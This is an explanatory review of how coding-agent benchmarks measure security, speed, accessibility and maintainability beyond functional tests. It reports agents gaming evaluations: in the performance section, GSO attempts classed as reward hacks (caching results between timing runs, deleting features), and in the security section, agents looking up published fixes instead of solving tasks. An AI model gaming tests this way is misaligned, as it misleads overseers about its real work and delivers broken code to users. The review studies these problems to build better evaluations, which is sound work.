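# Evaluating coding agents on quality attributes that no test checks

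## What a passing test leaves unchecked

A coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, edits code, looks at the result and, as *AgentSWE* (2026) defines it, decides what to try next. Programmers give it bug reports and feature requests and get back a patch, which is a set of changes to the existing code. Researchers mostly judge the patch with functional tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs, and model developers often train on the results. These tests catch wrong answers well but seldom show whether the code is secure, fast, usable by disabled people or easy for the next programmer to change. Researchers disagree about how to measure those properties and how responsible an agent should be for them when nobody asked for them.

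### How a repository benchmark scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow with *SWE-bench*. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (patches submitted for review) in 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. They kept the ones that the projects had merged into their main code and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. After a final check that the tests ran, 2,294 tasks remained. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the codebase as it stood before the human fix (438,000 lines on average), and must produce a patch. The human patches edit about 33 lines on average.

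Two groups of tests then determine the score. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the model's patch solved the reported problem. Every task has at least one of these. Tests in the second group passed before the change and must still pass after it, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. The median task has 51 of these. The model sees neither group, and it resolves the task only if every test passes.

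Most of this evaluation depends on what one contributor thought worth checking, because the tests that define success came with that contributor's fix. Jimenez and colleagues already considered tests alone insufficient, because they often found model-written code less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human solutions. In the 11 outputs they read closely, the models' code solved the exact problem but did little to match the style of the surrounding code, while many of the human patches also improved the structure of that code. But the best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks, so the quality of passing patches was not the most urgent problem.

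### Four attributes

The usual vocabulary for software quality comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces the 2023 text in full. The standard divides product quality into nine characteristics. Functional tests address one of them, functional suitability, which is roughly whether the product does what its users need. Three of the others matter here, along with accessibility, which fits the standard's categories less well.

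- Security is the capability to protect data, so that each person or program gets only the access it is entitled to, and to defend against attack.
- Performance, or "performance efficiency" in the standard, is the capability to work within set limits of time and throughput without wasting resources such as processor time and memory.
- Maintainability is the capability of being modified effectively and efficiently by the people meant to maintain the product. The standard breaks it down further, into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability.
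- Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use the product. The 2023 edition dropped the word and split the idea into "inclusivity" and "user assistance". A note in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft companion standard on measurement, adds that accessibility, like usability, is strictly speaking not a subcharacteristic of product quality at all.

That last point matters because the standard treats usability as outcomes for particular users in a particular context. Whether a web page is accessible also depends on who is using it and with what equipment.

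### One small function with four faults

Suppose a company asks an agent to let signed-in users download a report by typing its file name. The agent writes a web page with a text box and a server function that looks through a list of known reports to find a title for the download. The function then joins the typed name to the path of the reports folder and sends whatever file it finds there. The score depends on three hidden tests. The first requests an existing report and checks its contents, the second requests a missing report and checks for an error message, and the third checks that a signed-out visitor gets nothing. All three pass, as do the site's older tests, so the agent has resolved the task under the SWE-bench rule.

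The function never checks that the name a user types leads to a file inside the reports folder. Some names lead outside it, and the server will then send files that no user should see. None of the tests uses such a name. Somebody could add one that does, but a security requirement covers every possible input, and passing tests show only that the names they use are safe. An attacker needs only one unsafe name that nobody thought to test.

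The search is slow because it starts at the top of the list on every request and compares names one at a time, which takes about n/2 comparisons on average for n reports. The test data holds five reports, so the delay isn't noticeable. With a million reports, each download takes around 500,000 comparisons, while a table indexed by name would need a handful at any size. Both versions return the same file, so both pass a test that compares outputs. Catching the difference requires a much larger data set, a time limit, and a machine whose speed is consistent enough for the limit to be reliable.

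The words "File name" appear beside the text box, but nothing in the page's code connects them to it. A sighted user can still see what to type, but a screen reader, which reads pages aloud for blind people, may announce only that there is a text box. The tests locate the box by an internal identifier, so they pass whether or not the label is connected. This gap is typical. *Accessibility in Software Practice* (2021), a study of practitioners, reports that developers are unlikely to write dedicated accessibility tests and that existing test suites miss many accessibility problems.

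Finally, the agent copied about thirty lines from an existing helper function, which sends the browser a file's type and size, instead of calling it. The two copies behave identically today, so even in principle no functional test can distinguish this patch from one that reused the helper. But if someone later corrects the helper without knowing about the copy, the copy will stay uncorrected. Maintainability is the only one of the ISO standard's nine characteristics that the standard does not list as a significant influence on a product's primary users. It affects the people who change the code, while a functional test exercises the program as a user would.

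People usually derive tests from written requirements, and developers also write down some of these requirements far more often than others. In *GitReq* (2026), a dataset of requirement texts from 4,080 GitHub repositories, security accounts for 26.1% of the texts and performance for 23.9%, but maintainability for only 2.3%. The dataset has no category for accessibility.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

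The task in the example mentioned none of the four things that went wrong. Each is an unstated requirement, meaning something the user or the project expects of the code but the task does not state. Some unstated requirements come from law, since accessibility and data-protection statutes can bind the company whatever its task descriptions contain. Others come from project conventions, and the existing helper was evidence of one. Others come from professional norms, such as distrusting file names that come from outside and avoiding a slow search over a list that will grow. Still others follow from the user's evident purpose. Someone who limits downloads to signed-in users and to reports obviously does not want the server's other files to leak.

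*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects people's habit of leaving requirements unstated to the conversational maxim of saying no more than the listener needs, and to the way customers never mention features they take for granted. This does no harm when both sides share the same background knowledge, but an agent may not share it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system to new code correctly carried over the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks. It missed others that were in optional parameters and configuration values, including one that stopped users from deleting certain default codes. This was a case study of one migration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

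Anyone building a benchmark for such requirements must decide whether to state them in the task, and either choice has a drawback. If the download task includes an instruction to make sure users cannot reach files outside the folder, the score measures requested quality, which is mostly obedience to an instruction. That is worth knowing, but a user who could write the instruction had already spotted the danger. If the instruction is left out, the score measures default quality, which is how well an agent's code meets such requirements when the task does not mention them. This is closer to what most users get, but the builder has to justify failing an agent for omitting a protection that the task did not request.

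Even for plain functionality, benchmark tests often don't match the task description. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description never mentioned. For example, one human patch had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. In another 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a particular name for a new function. Agents that failed these tests had often done what the task asked.

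So the builder needs a way to separate fair expectations from arbitrary ones. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, counts a task as underspecified when its hidden tests enforce requirements that are "not reasonably inferable". Its reviewing agents could read the rest of the repository, because nearby code and conventions often clarify requirements that seem ambiguous from the task alone. By that standard, it would be fair to penalize the download patch for its copied helper, since the original was in the repository.

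Yao and colleagues try to make the line exact. Write B(T) for the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) for the behaviour that the prompt requires, and B(G) for everything the human reference solution does. In a well-formed task each set contains the one before it:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

Anything the reference solution does beyond B(T) is either stated in the prompt, implied by it, or incidental, meaning that the solution's author happened to choose it. Agents must deliver what is stated and may ignore what is incidental. For an implied requirement q, Yao and colleagues use the models as the sample of readers. A model "skips" q if most of its passing attempts at the task fail a test for q, and ρ(q) is the share of models that skip it. If ρ(q) is at most 1/2, at least half the models worked out the requirement without being told, so missing it counts as a failure. If ρ(q) is higher, they blame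 the prompt.

This rule is sensible for ambiguous functionality but unsuitable for quality attributes. If five of six models leave the text box unlabelled, ρ is 5/6 and the rule excuses all five, even though the missing label is just as much of a problem for the blind user. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour. Their method also requires each new test to pass on the human reference solution, so it can never penalise an agent for a fault that the reference solution shares.

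Other benchmarks take their standard from an existing project or from a client. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to build whole applications from short descriptions and scores function and quality separately. Most of the quality scores compare the generated application with a real project. The efficiency score is min(1, T_ref/T_gen), where T_ref is the running time of the human project and T_gen that of the generated one, so code that takes twice as long scores 0.5. The human project shows that the standard is attainable, but any faults it has become part of the standard. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses 100 tasks from paid freelance jobs whose first request left out requirements critical to delivery, and lets the agent ask a simulated client who knows the missing parts. In practice, asking helps only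 if the agent notices that something is missing and the client has thought about it, and a client may never have considered details such as file paths.

Law and visible project conventions seem to be the strongest basis for holding an agent to an unstated requirement, because they would bind a human contractor given the same task. Professional norms are more open to dispute. Few programmers would dispute that the download function should stay inside its folder, but they can reasonably disagree about how fast a search must be when nothing in the task indicates the list's size.

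### Why test scores stopped being enough

Test scores were more informative to users when agents failed most tasks. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent leaderboard, at 97.00%, and two other models scored above 96%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026, citing contamination as well as the flawed tests. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks, so all of them had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82, and considered these extremely difficult or impossible to solve as set. The leading model's score of 97% leaves only 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so it must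 have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed well what the tests required, but memorization of the published fixes is at least as likely an explanation.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. Yao and colleagues measured this kind of error directly by having an agent write new tests for each passing patch. They found that 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified violated a requirement of the task, compared with 34.4% over five benchmarks. The SWE-bench Verified figure is low partly because of their rule for implied requirements. They ran only one model there, twice per task, so the rule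 as written can count a missed implied requirement only when one passing attempt met it and the other did not.

Better tests would fix much of this, but they would mostly improve how we measure function. Code with a slow search or a copied helper function would still pass. Research on the other attributes is plentiful but fragmented. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of model-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve. Most of these studies therefore could not show whether a technique that makes code safer, for example, also makes it harder to read.

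Researchers propose different remedies. Some run the finished code against specialised checks, such as attacks, timing runs and accessibility scans. Others inspect the source text without running it, or ask reviewers for a verdict, as the research organisation METR did when it showed passing patches to project maintainers. Others have the code changed later and see how much trouble that causes. Some expect good tests and better models to solve most of the problem.

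## Testing security by attacking the code

One response to these gaps is to write tests for every quality that matters. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *CWEval*, their benchmark of 119 short security-critical tasks, as "outcome-driven", meaning that they run each program and check for a harmful result. Earlier benchmarks mostly scanned the source text for suspicious patterns. Scanners miss problems because programmers can write the same fault in many ways, and they raise false alarms because safe code can look like a fault. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which compares successive generations of models, uses CWEval because a program fails its security tests only if it misbehaves under attack, "not because its code resembles a vulnerable pattern".

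A successful executable attack also proves that a program is insecure, whatever anyone thinks of its code. Checks that interact with the program only from outside, as an attacker would, work for any programming language. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) could therefore reuse the attacks written for its 28 applications across 14 web frameworks.

However, an executable check can still be just a text search. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started from an existing collection of reproducible vulnerabilities and found that many of its security tests only looked for a keyword or an error message in the source, so code could pass by containing the right comment. They rewrote the tests and tried each one on a decoy, the vulnerable code with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments. The decoy behaves exactly like the vulnerable code, so they dropped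 any task whose security tests it passed.

### How an exploit test works

The download function in the earlier example passed its functional tests although it could send users files from outside the reports folder. An exploit test checks for this flaw by attacking the running program. It puts a file with recognisable contents outside the folder, requests it the way an attacker might, and fails the program if those contents come back. The test accepts any defence that works, whether the program rejects the suspicious name, cleans it up or looks it up in a list of allowed reports.

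Some flaws have to be detected in other ways. Peng and colleagues set a time limit to catch programs that a crafted input can stall, and compile C programs with a tool that reports illegal memory access. Vero and colleagues search the program's database after the run for unprotected passwords and other sensitive data.

Evaluators also have to check the tests themselves, usually by running them on a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same program. The vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the repaired version must pass both. These results show that the flaw is real, that the functional tests miss it, and that a programmer can remove it without breaking anything the task asked for.

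### Scoring function and security together

A program that does nothing can pass security tests because there is nothing in it to attack. Wu and colleagues found this when they tested 762 candidate tasks with an agent that changed nothing. The agent passed the security tests in eight of them, mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code, so they withdrew those tasks.

A model can also look secure by avoiding risky operations, and testing function and security on separate tasks can hide this. Peng and colleagues retested a small model trained with SafeCoder, a method for making models write safer code. SafeCoder's developers had tested function on ordinary programming tasks and security on different ones, and found much safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval's tasks, which test the same program for both, the training reduced the share of working programs from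 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. Ordinary programming exercises seldom need those operations, so a separate test of function would not reveal the loss.

Benchmarks therefore count a success only when one program passes both kinds of test. The standard formula is pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. An evaluator has the model write n programs, where n is at least k, and counts the c programs that succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n programs, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. So

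pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. For the joint score, c counts only the programs that are both correct and secure. Peng and colleagues call this func-sec@k, and Vero and colleagues call it sec_pass@k.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task, of which 6 are correct and 3 are both correct and secure. With one attempt, the functional score is 0.60 and the joint score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. With five attempts, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no program that is both correct and secure, so the joint score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

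The higher number is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the five programs is secure. Functional tests filter out the incorrect programs, but half of the correct ones are insecure, so a user who picks a passing program at random has a 0.50 chance of getting a secure one. Scores for a single attempt are closer to what most users get, and all the benchmark results below use a single attempt.

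### From code completion to real projects

Concern about the security of AI-generated code predates coding agents. In 2021, as Kadam recounts, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool, prompts built around high-risk weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers used static analysis and manual inspection instead of attacks, and they did not check whether the programs worked. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

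Vero and colleagues test models on backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle requests from strangers. Each of their 392 tasks combines one of 28 applications, such as a forum or a file search, with one of 14 frameworks. Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them on sample solutions by people and by a model. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs among the 11 models, at 60%. The attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, at 35%.

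One of the applications is a calculator that works out a formula typed by the user. The easiest solution runs the text as code. This gives the right answers, but it also runs any other code a user types. Secure solutions to this task were 15.1% longer on average than vulnerable ones, compared with 5.9% across the benchmark. By October 2026, the best joint score in Kadam's tests on the same tasks was 58.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

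BaxBench's applications are written from scratch, whereas agents often work on existing code. Each of the 105 tasks in *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes from a C or C++ project in which a human developer introduced a memory flaw while making a change. The agent gets the project as it stood just before that change, and a description of the same job. To find the change that introduced each flaw, Chen and colleagues picked candidate changes from the version history, then ran a known attack on the versions before and after each one. They accepted a candidate only if the attack failed on the earlier version and worked on the later one. Only 105 of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities passed this and their other filters. The best combination, the open-source agent framework SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct patches for 46.7% of the tasks, and patches that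 were both correct and secure for 23.8%.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, SusVibes, built from 186 features of real Python projects. For each task, the researchers take a published security fix, return to the version of the code before it, delete the affected feature and ask an agent to write it again. The security tests come from the developers who made the fix. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features for 57.0% of the tasks, but working and secure ones for only 11.8%, even though its prompt included a general reminder about security.

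In one of these failures, the agent rewrote a password-checking function in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version runs a dummy check in certain cases so that every request takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in those cases. Its answers were correct, but an attacker who timed them could work out which user names existed.

### SusVibes, then and now

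Others have since run newer agents on SusVibes. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard called *Agent Security League*. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) used the benchmark to test a repair method, and Kadam tested thirteen models on it in October 2026. The table shows one agent from each source. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of working solutions that fail the security tests.

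| Source | Agent | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
| Kadam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 40% |

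The ten strongest models that Kadam tested wrote working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of tasks, which is the gap between their two scores. That gap has changed little since the 2025 agent, which had a gap of 45 points. But far more solutions work now, so the chance that a working solution is insecure has roughly halved, from 79% to 40% for the best agent. That chance is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to trust a patch that passes its tests.

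The size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.4's joint score was 17.3% in Endor Labs' run and 28.5% in the other, perhaps partly because the software around the model differed. Endor Labs also found that agents with access to the version history and the web routinely looked up the known fix instead of working one out. Any benchmark built from published fixes has this weakness, and newer models may also have seen the fixes in training. But the stronger models in Kadam's tests also did better on BaxBench and CWEval, whose tasks don't come from published fixes, so at least some of the progress is probably real.

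### A harder set of real vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability becomes three tasks, for 450 in total. The agent has to fill in the affected functions in one, rewrite whole files in another, and rebuild a larger part of the project in the third. The task descriptions never mention security. Agents have no network access, and the projects come without their version history or compiled copies of the missing code, which blocks the easy ways of looking up an answer.

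Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of these tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of them. The other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rewrite a Java service that imports data from uploaded archives. It read eleven files for context, wrote the service and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug with damaged archives. The checks were careful but covered only the behaviour in the task description. The service passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because Kimi K3 had used a library's default way of reading the data, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe option and passed every test.

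Remembering the original project doesn't always help, either. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability.

Insecure code nearby may have a similar effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents writing backends produced secure code less often next to insecure code than when they worked from scratch, and more often next to secure code. SusVibes and LSCBench both give the agent a project in its state before the fix, so their scores partly reflect how secure the surrounding code is. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that agents were no less secure when they rebuilt a large part of a project than when they filled in a single function, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly more secure when rebuilding the larger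 part.

These scores do not estimate how often agents' everyday code is vulnerable, because the benchmark builders choose tasks where a serious flaw is likely. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. A low score does not show that agents are worse than people either. Every task in SusVibes and SecureVibeBench is one that a human developer got wrong, so the original human code would score zero.

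### What an attack can miss

An exploit test finds only the flaws that its author thought of. Vero and colleagues reply that their results are still a "sound upper bound" on security, because a successful attack proves that a program is insecure, and undiscovered flaws can only make the true share of secure programs lower than the score. They are right, so these benchmarks are more reliable when they show that a program is insecure than when they find no flaw. A score of 58.5% means that at most 58.5% of the programs are safe to put online.

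The bound is less helpful for comparing models, because a model whose mistakes happen to be ones the attacks don't cover will look better than it is. Vero and colleagues add that they derive the attacks from what each application has to do, so the attacks cover the dangers that matter in use. That seems too optimistic, because an agent can add a feature nobody asked for, and no attack based on the specification would target it.

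The problem is greater when each task has only one known flaw. Chen and colleagues therefore also run a static scanner, and they count a patch as secure only if the scanner raises no new alarm. Of all patches, 4.9% were correct and free of the known flaw but flagged by the scanner as suspicious. When they checked 120 flagged programs by hand, they found that about half were harmless and 11.4% were definitely vulnerable. So the scanner found few certain flaws that the attacks had missed, though scanners miss some flaws too.

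### The cost in expert time

Writing good attacks requires security expertise. Wu and colleagues used five security experts, and reviewing a scenario took 20 to 45 minutes. One pass over the final 150 scenarios therefore takes 50 to about 110 hours, not counting discarded scenarios or the time spent writing tests. Peng and colleagues say that CWEval has only 119 tasks because they had limited staff.

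Benchmark builders have found ways to reduce this effort. BaxBench uses one set of attacks for 14 frameworks. Zhao and colleagues automated most of the work of turning published fixes into tasks, and Wu and colleagues had an AI agent draft tests for the experts to correct. These methods make benchmarks easier to build, but they don't help much with a company's own new feature, which has no published fix and no existing attacks.

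### Failing code for a risk the task did not imply

An exploit test can also be unfair if the task gives no reason to expect an attack. Suppose a function opens whatever file its caller names, and the task doesn't say who the caller is. If only a company's own programs call it, accepting any name may be fine. Peng and colleagues therefore require the danger to follow from the task, either because the work is inherently sensitive or because the description says a value comes from a user. The description must not hint at the defence, so even variable names may not contain words like "safe" and "unsafe".

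Tests taken from a real fix can also reject valid solutions that differ from the original developer's, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Zhao and colleagues had people review every security test and rewrite those that would have failed an equally secure alternative. They also compared each line of the repaired code with the task description. If the code did something the description didn't call for, they generated the task again.

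LSCBench's results show how hard this distinction is to make. Pooled over the six models, 34.3% of attempts at the memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The figure was 0.7% for tasks about exposing information and 2.4% for tasks about stopping a server from contacting addresses it should refuse. Wu and colleagues explain that a careful programmer checks memory bounds anyway, while the other defences depend on a policy that the description never states, such as which data a response may reveal. They take the low scores as evidence that agents don't think about how people will use and attack the code.

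But if nothing in the description or the surrounding code shows which data are private, a human contractor would probably have to ask, and the agent had nobody to ask. Some of these failures may be due more to the task than to the agent. They don't, however, explain the low overall score. The two groups make up only 15 of the 150 scenarios, and leaving them out would raise Claude Fable 5's result from 25.1% to about 27%.

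## Measuring speed against expert code

Evaluators can test performance by running the code, as they do with security, but a running time is hard to judge by itself because eight seconds may be excellent for one job and terrible for another. They usually find a case where a skilled programmer made some code faster, give an agent the code from before that change, and compare the agent's speedup with the programmer's.

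### Turning seconds into a score

The comparison needs three timings of the same workload, a script that puts the code through a realistic job. Suppose the original code takes 12 seconds, the expert's version 3 and the agent's 8. The expert's speedup is 12/3 = 4 and the agent's is 12/8 = 1.5, so the agent achieved 1.5/4 = 0.375 of the expert's speedup. The original time cancels out of this ratio:

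(T_original / T_agent) / (T_original / T_expert) = T_expert / T_agent = 3/8

The ratio differs from the share of time saved, which is 44% here because the agent saved four seconds and the expert saved nine. An agent that changed nothing would still score 3/12 = 0.25, and it would score close to 1 on a task where the expert sped the code up very little.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as solved if the patch is correct and the ratio is at least 0.95. In the example, the agent's code would have to finish within about 3.16 seconds, so at 8 seconds it gets no credit. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the ratio over all tasks.

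The workload matters as much as the formula, because a script that barely runs the slow code will show no gain from fixing it. Ma and colleagues wrote their workloads by hand. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads from the expert patches instead, 47% showed no significant speedup.

### Optimising on request

In GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, the agent has explicit instructions to make existing code faster. The GSO prompt, which is reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, contains an instruction to shorten a given script's running time and a warning against tuning the code to that script's inputs. These benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent optimises code when told to, not the default quality of its code.

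- GSO has 102 tasks from 10 codebases. Shetty and colleagues used a language model to find commits that improved performance and to write timing tests for them, then kept the commits with substantial gains. The agent sees one test, and the evaluators run all of them. About 60% of the tasks need changes outside Python, often in C or C++.
- *SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks from nine projects. It uses the projects' own unit tests to check both correctness and speed, and tells the agent which functions to optimise.
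- SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data and scientific work. The agent gets a slow workload and must find the cause itself, as well as the existing tests that its patch must not break.

The first GSO results were poor. The best model, Claude 4.0, solved under 5% of the tasks, although about 70% of its patches were correct. Giving o4-mini a written plan of the expert's optimisation raised its score only to 5.7%, so finding the right idea was not its only problem. Scores then rose quickly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, collected the public results for eight models as of 30 April 2026:

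| Model | GSO tasks solved | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio to expert on SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

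SWE-Perf is missing because it had released no comparable agent outputs.

The last two columns seem to contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.6 was as fast as the expert on the median task, yet its overall score suggests that it reached less than a sixth of expert speedup. The cause is the harmonic mean, which Ma and colleagues use to combine the ratios r over N tasks:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

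Each term 1/r is the agent's running time divided by the expert's. A score of 0.225 means that if every expert version took one second, running all the agent's versions would take about 4.4 times as long as running all the expert's. A few very slow results can dominate that total. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was 0.00134, and Chen and colleagues calculate that this task alone accounts for a third of the model's score weight. Leaving it out would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34, an increase almost as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M3, which LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists at 0.348 in June 2026.

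Ma and colleagues' summary, that agents achieve less than 0.23 of expert speedup on average, therefore describes a typical patch poorly. In their own results, 43% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches were faster than the expert's, another 47% were faster than the original code, and 9% failed the tests. The harmonic mean suits someone who cares most about rare but severe failures. When Chen and colleagues limited how much a single task could count, six of the eight models changed rank.

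The remaining shortfalls are mostly speedups that the agents missed. Ma and colleagues found that over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions the agents never edited, and that agents tended to stop after their first measurable improvement. In one task from the pandas data library, the expert avoided a slow conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that worked only when no data were missing, which made the workload 2.3 times faster.

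More recent results suggest further progress, but they use different measures. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a GSO score of 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in September. Scores also depended on the agent framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 1.0% in one and 13.1% in another. In October, Kadam ran thirteen models on GSO and SWE-fficiency. Their scores correlated strongly (0.95 and 0.98) with their success on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks graded on whether the code works. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), published in November, the median speedup was 4.7-fold for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and 3.4-fold to 3.6-fold for three models from OpenAI and Google. These speedups are relative to the starting code, so they alone don't show how close the models came to an expert.

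Some measured gains are fake. Shetty and Jain (2025) classed 30% of recent models' GSO attempts as reward hacks, such as storing answers between timing runs or deleting features. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. The GSO leaderboard now includes a score adjusted for detected hacks, and Ma and colleagues' software rejects patches that reuse results between runs or check whether an evaluation is in progress.

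Chen and colleagues also pooled ten public submissions and found that at least one matched or beat the expert's speed on 384 of the 450 tasks whose timings were reproducible on other machines. No single agent did this well, but someone with a reliable workload can time ten patches and keep the fastest correct one. Choosing the best patch this way is seldom possible for security.

### Whether ordinary code is needlessly slow

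Other benchmarks give the model a programming problem and compare any correct program it writes with human solutions. *EffiBench-X* (2025) does this in six languages. The best of the 26 models it tested, Qwen3-32B, reached about 62% of human efficiency on average. Mercury, an older benchmark, ranks each program's running time among those of human solutions. EvalPerf runs programs on inputs that require heavy computation and counts the instructions the processor executes.

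Kadam re-ran all three benchmarks in October 2026 and found little sign that stronger models write faster code by default. Across thirteen models, success on recent programming contests correlated at only 0.22 with the EvalPerf score and 0.15 with the Mercury score. On EffiBench-X, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 47.8% of the human standard in a single attempt, behind the much weaker Gemma 4 31B at 62.2%. So models seem to be getting much better at optimising code when asked, but not at writing fast code by default.

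That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the correlations suggest. Kadam scored every program whether or not it was correct, which may inflate weak models' scores, since an incorrect program can be very fast. The tests may also be too light to reveal differences between models. Kadam cites a study by Le and colleagues, who ran 1,538 tasks from EffiBench (the predecessor of EffiBench-X), Mercury, EvalPerf and a similar benchmark 30 times each. Only 6.11% of the solutions supplied as fast examples were significantly faster than the standard ones.

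These problems are also short and self-contained, so they wouldn't reveal the search in the download function, which was harmless with five reports but slow with a million. The whole-application benchmark by Pan and colleagues is closer to ordinary work because it times complete programs against real projects.

### When a gain is only noise

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, because other work competes for the processor and memory. Kadam reports that *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) measured run-to-run variation of 12% in clock time and 0.03% in instruction counts. The variation in clock time is a serious problem for benchmarks that time each program only once, which include EffiBench and Mercury according to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026).

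A standard formula shows how large a gain must be before a comparison can detect it reliably. If σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement, as a fraction of the running time, and each version runs n times, then

smallest detectable speedup ≈ exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n)

The 2.8 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. If the 12% is treated as σ and runs are independent, one run of each version can detect only a speedup of about 1.6-fold or more. Thirty runs of each can detect a speedup of about 9%, and detecting a 5% speedup takes about 95 runs of each. One instruction count of each version can detect a difference of about 0.1%.

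Even repeated runs on one machine don't show that a gain will appear on another. Chen and colleagues ran the expert patches from all three optimisation benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They ran each patch three times on each machine type, twelve times in all, and applied the rule that each benchmark's builders had originally used to accept the task.

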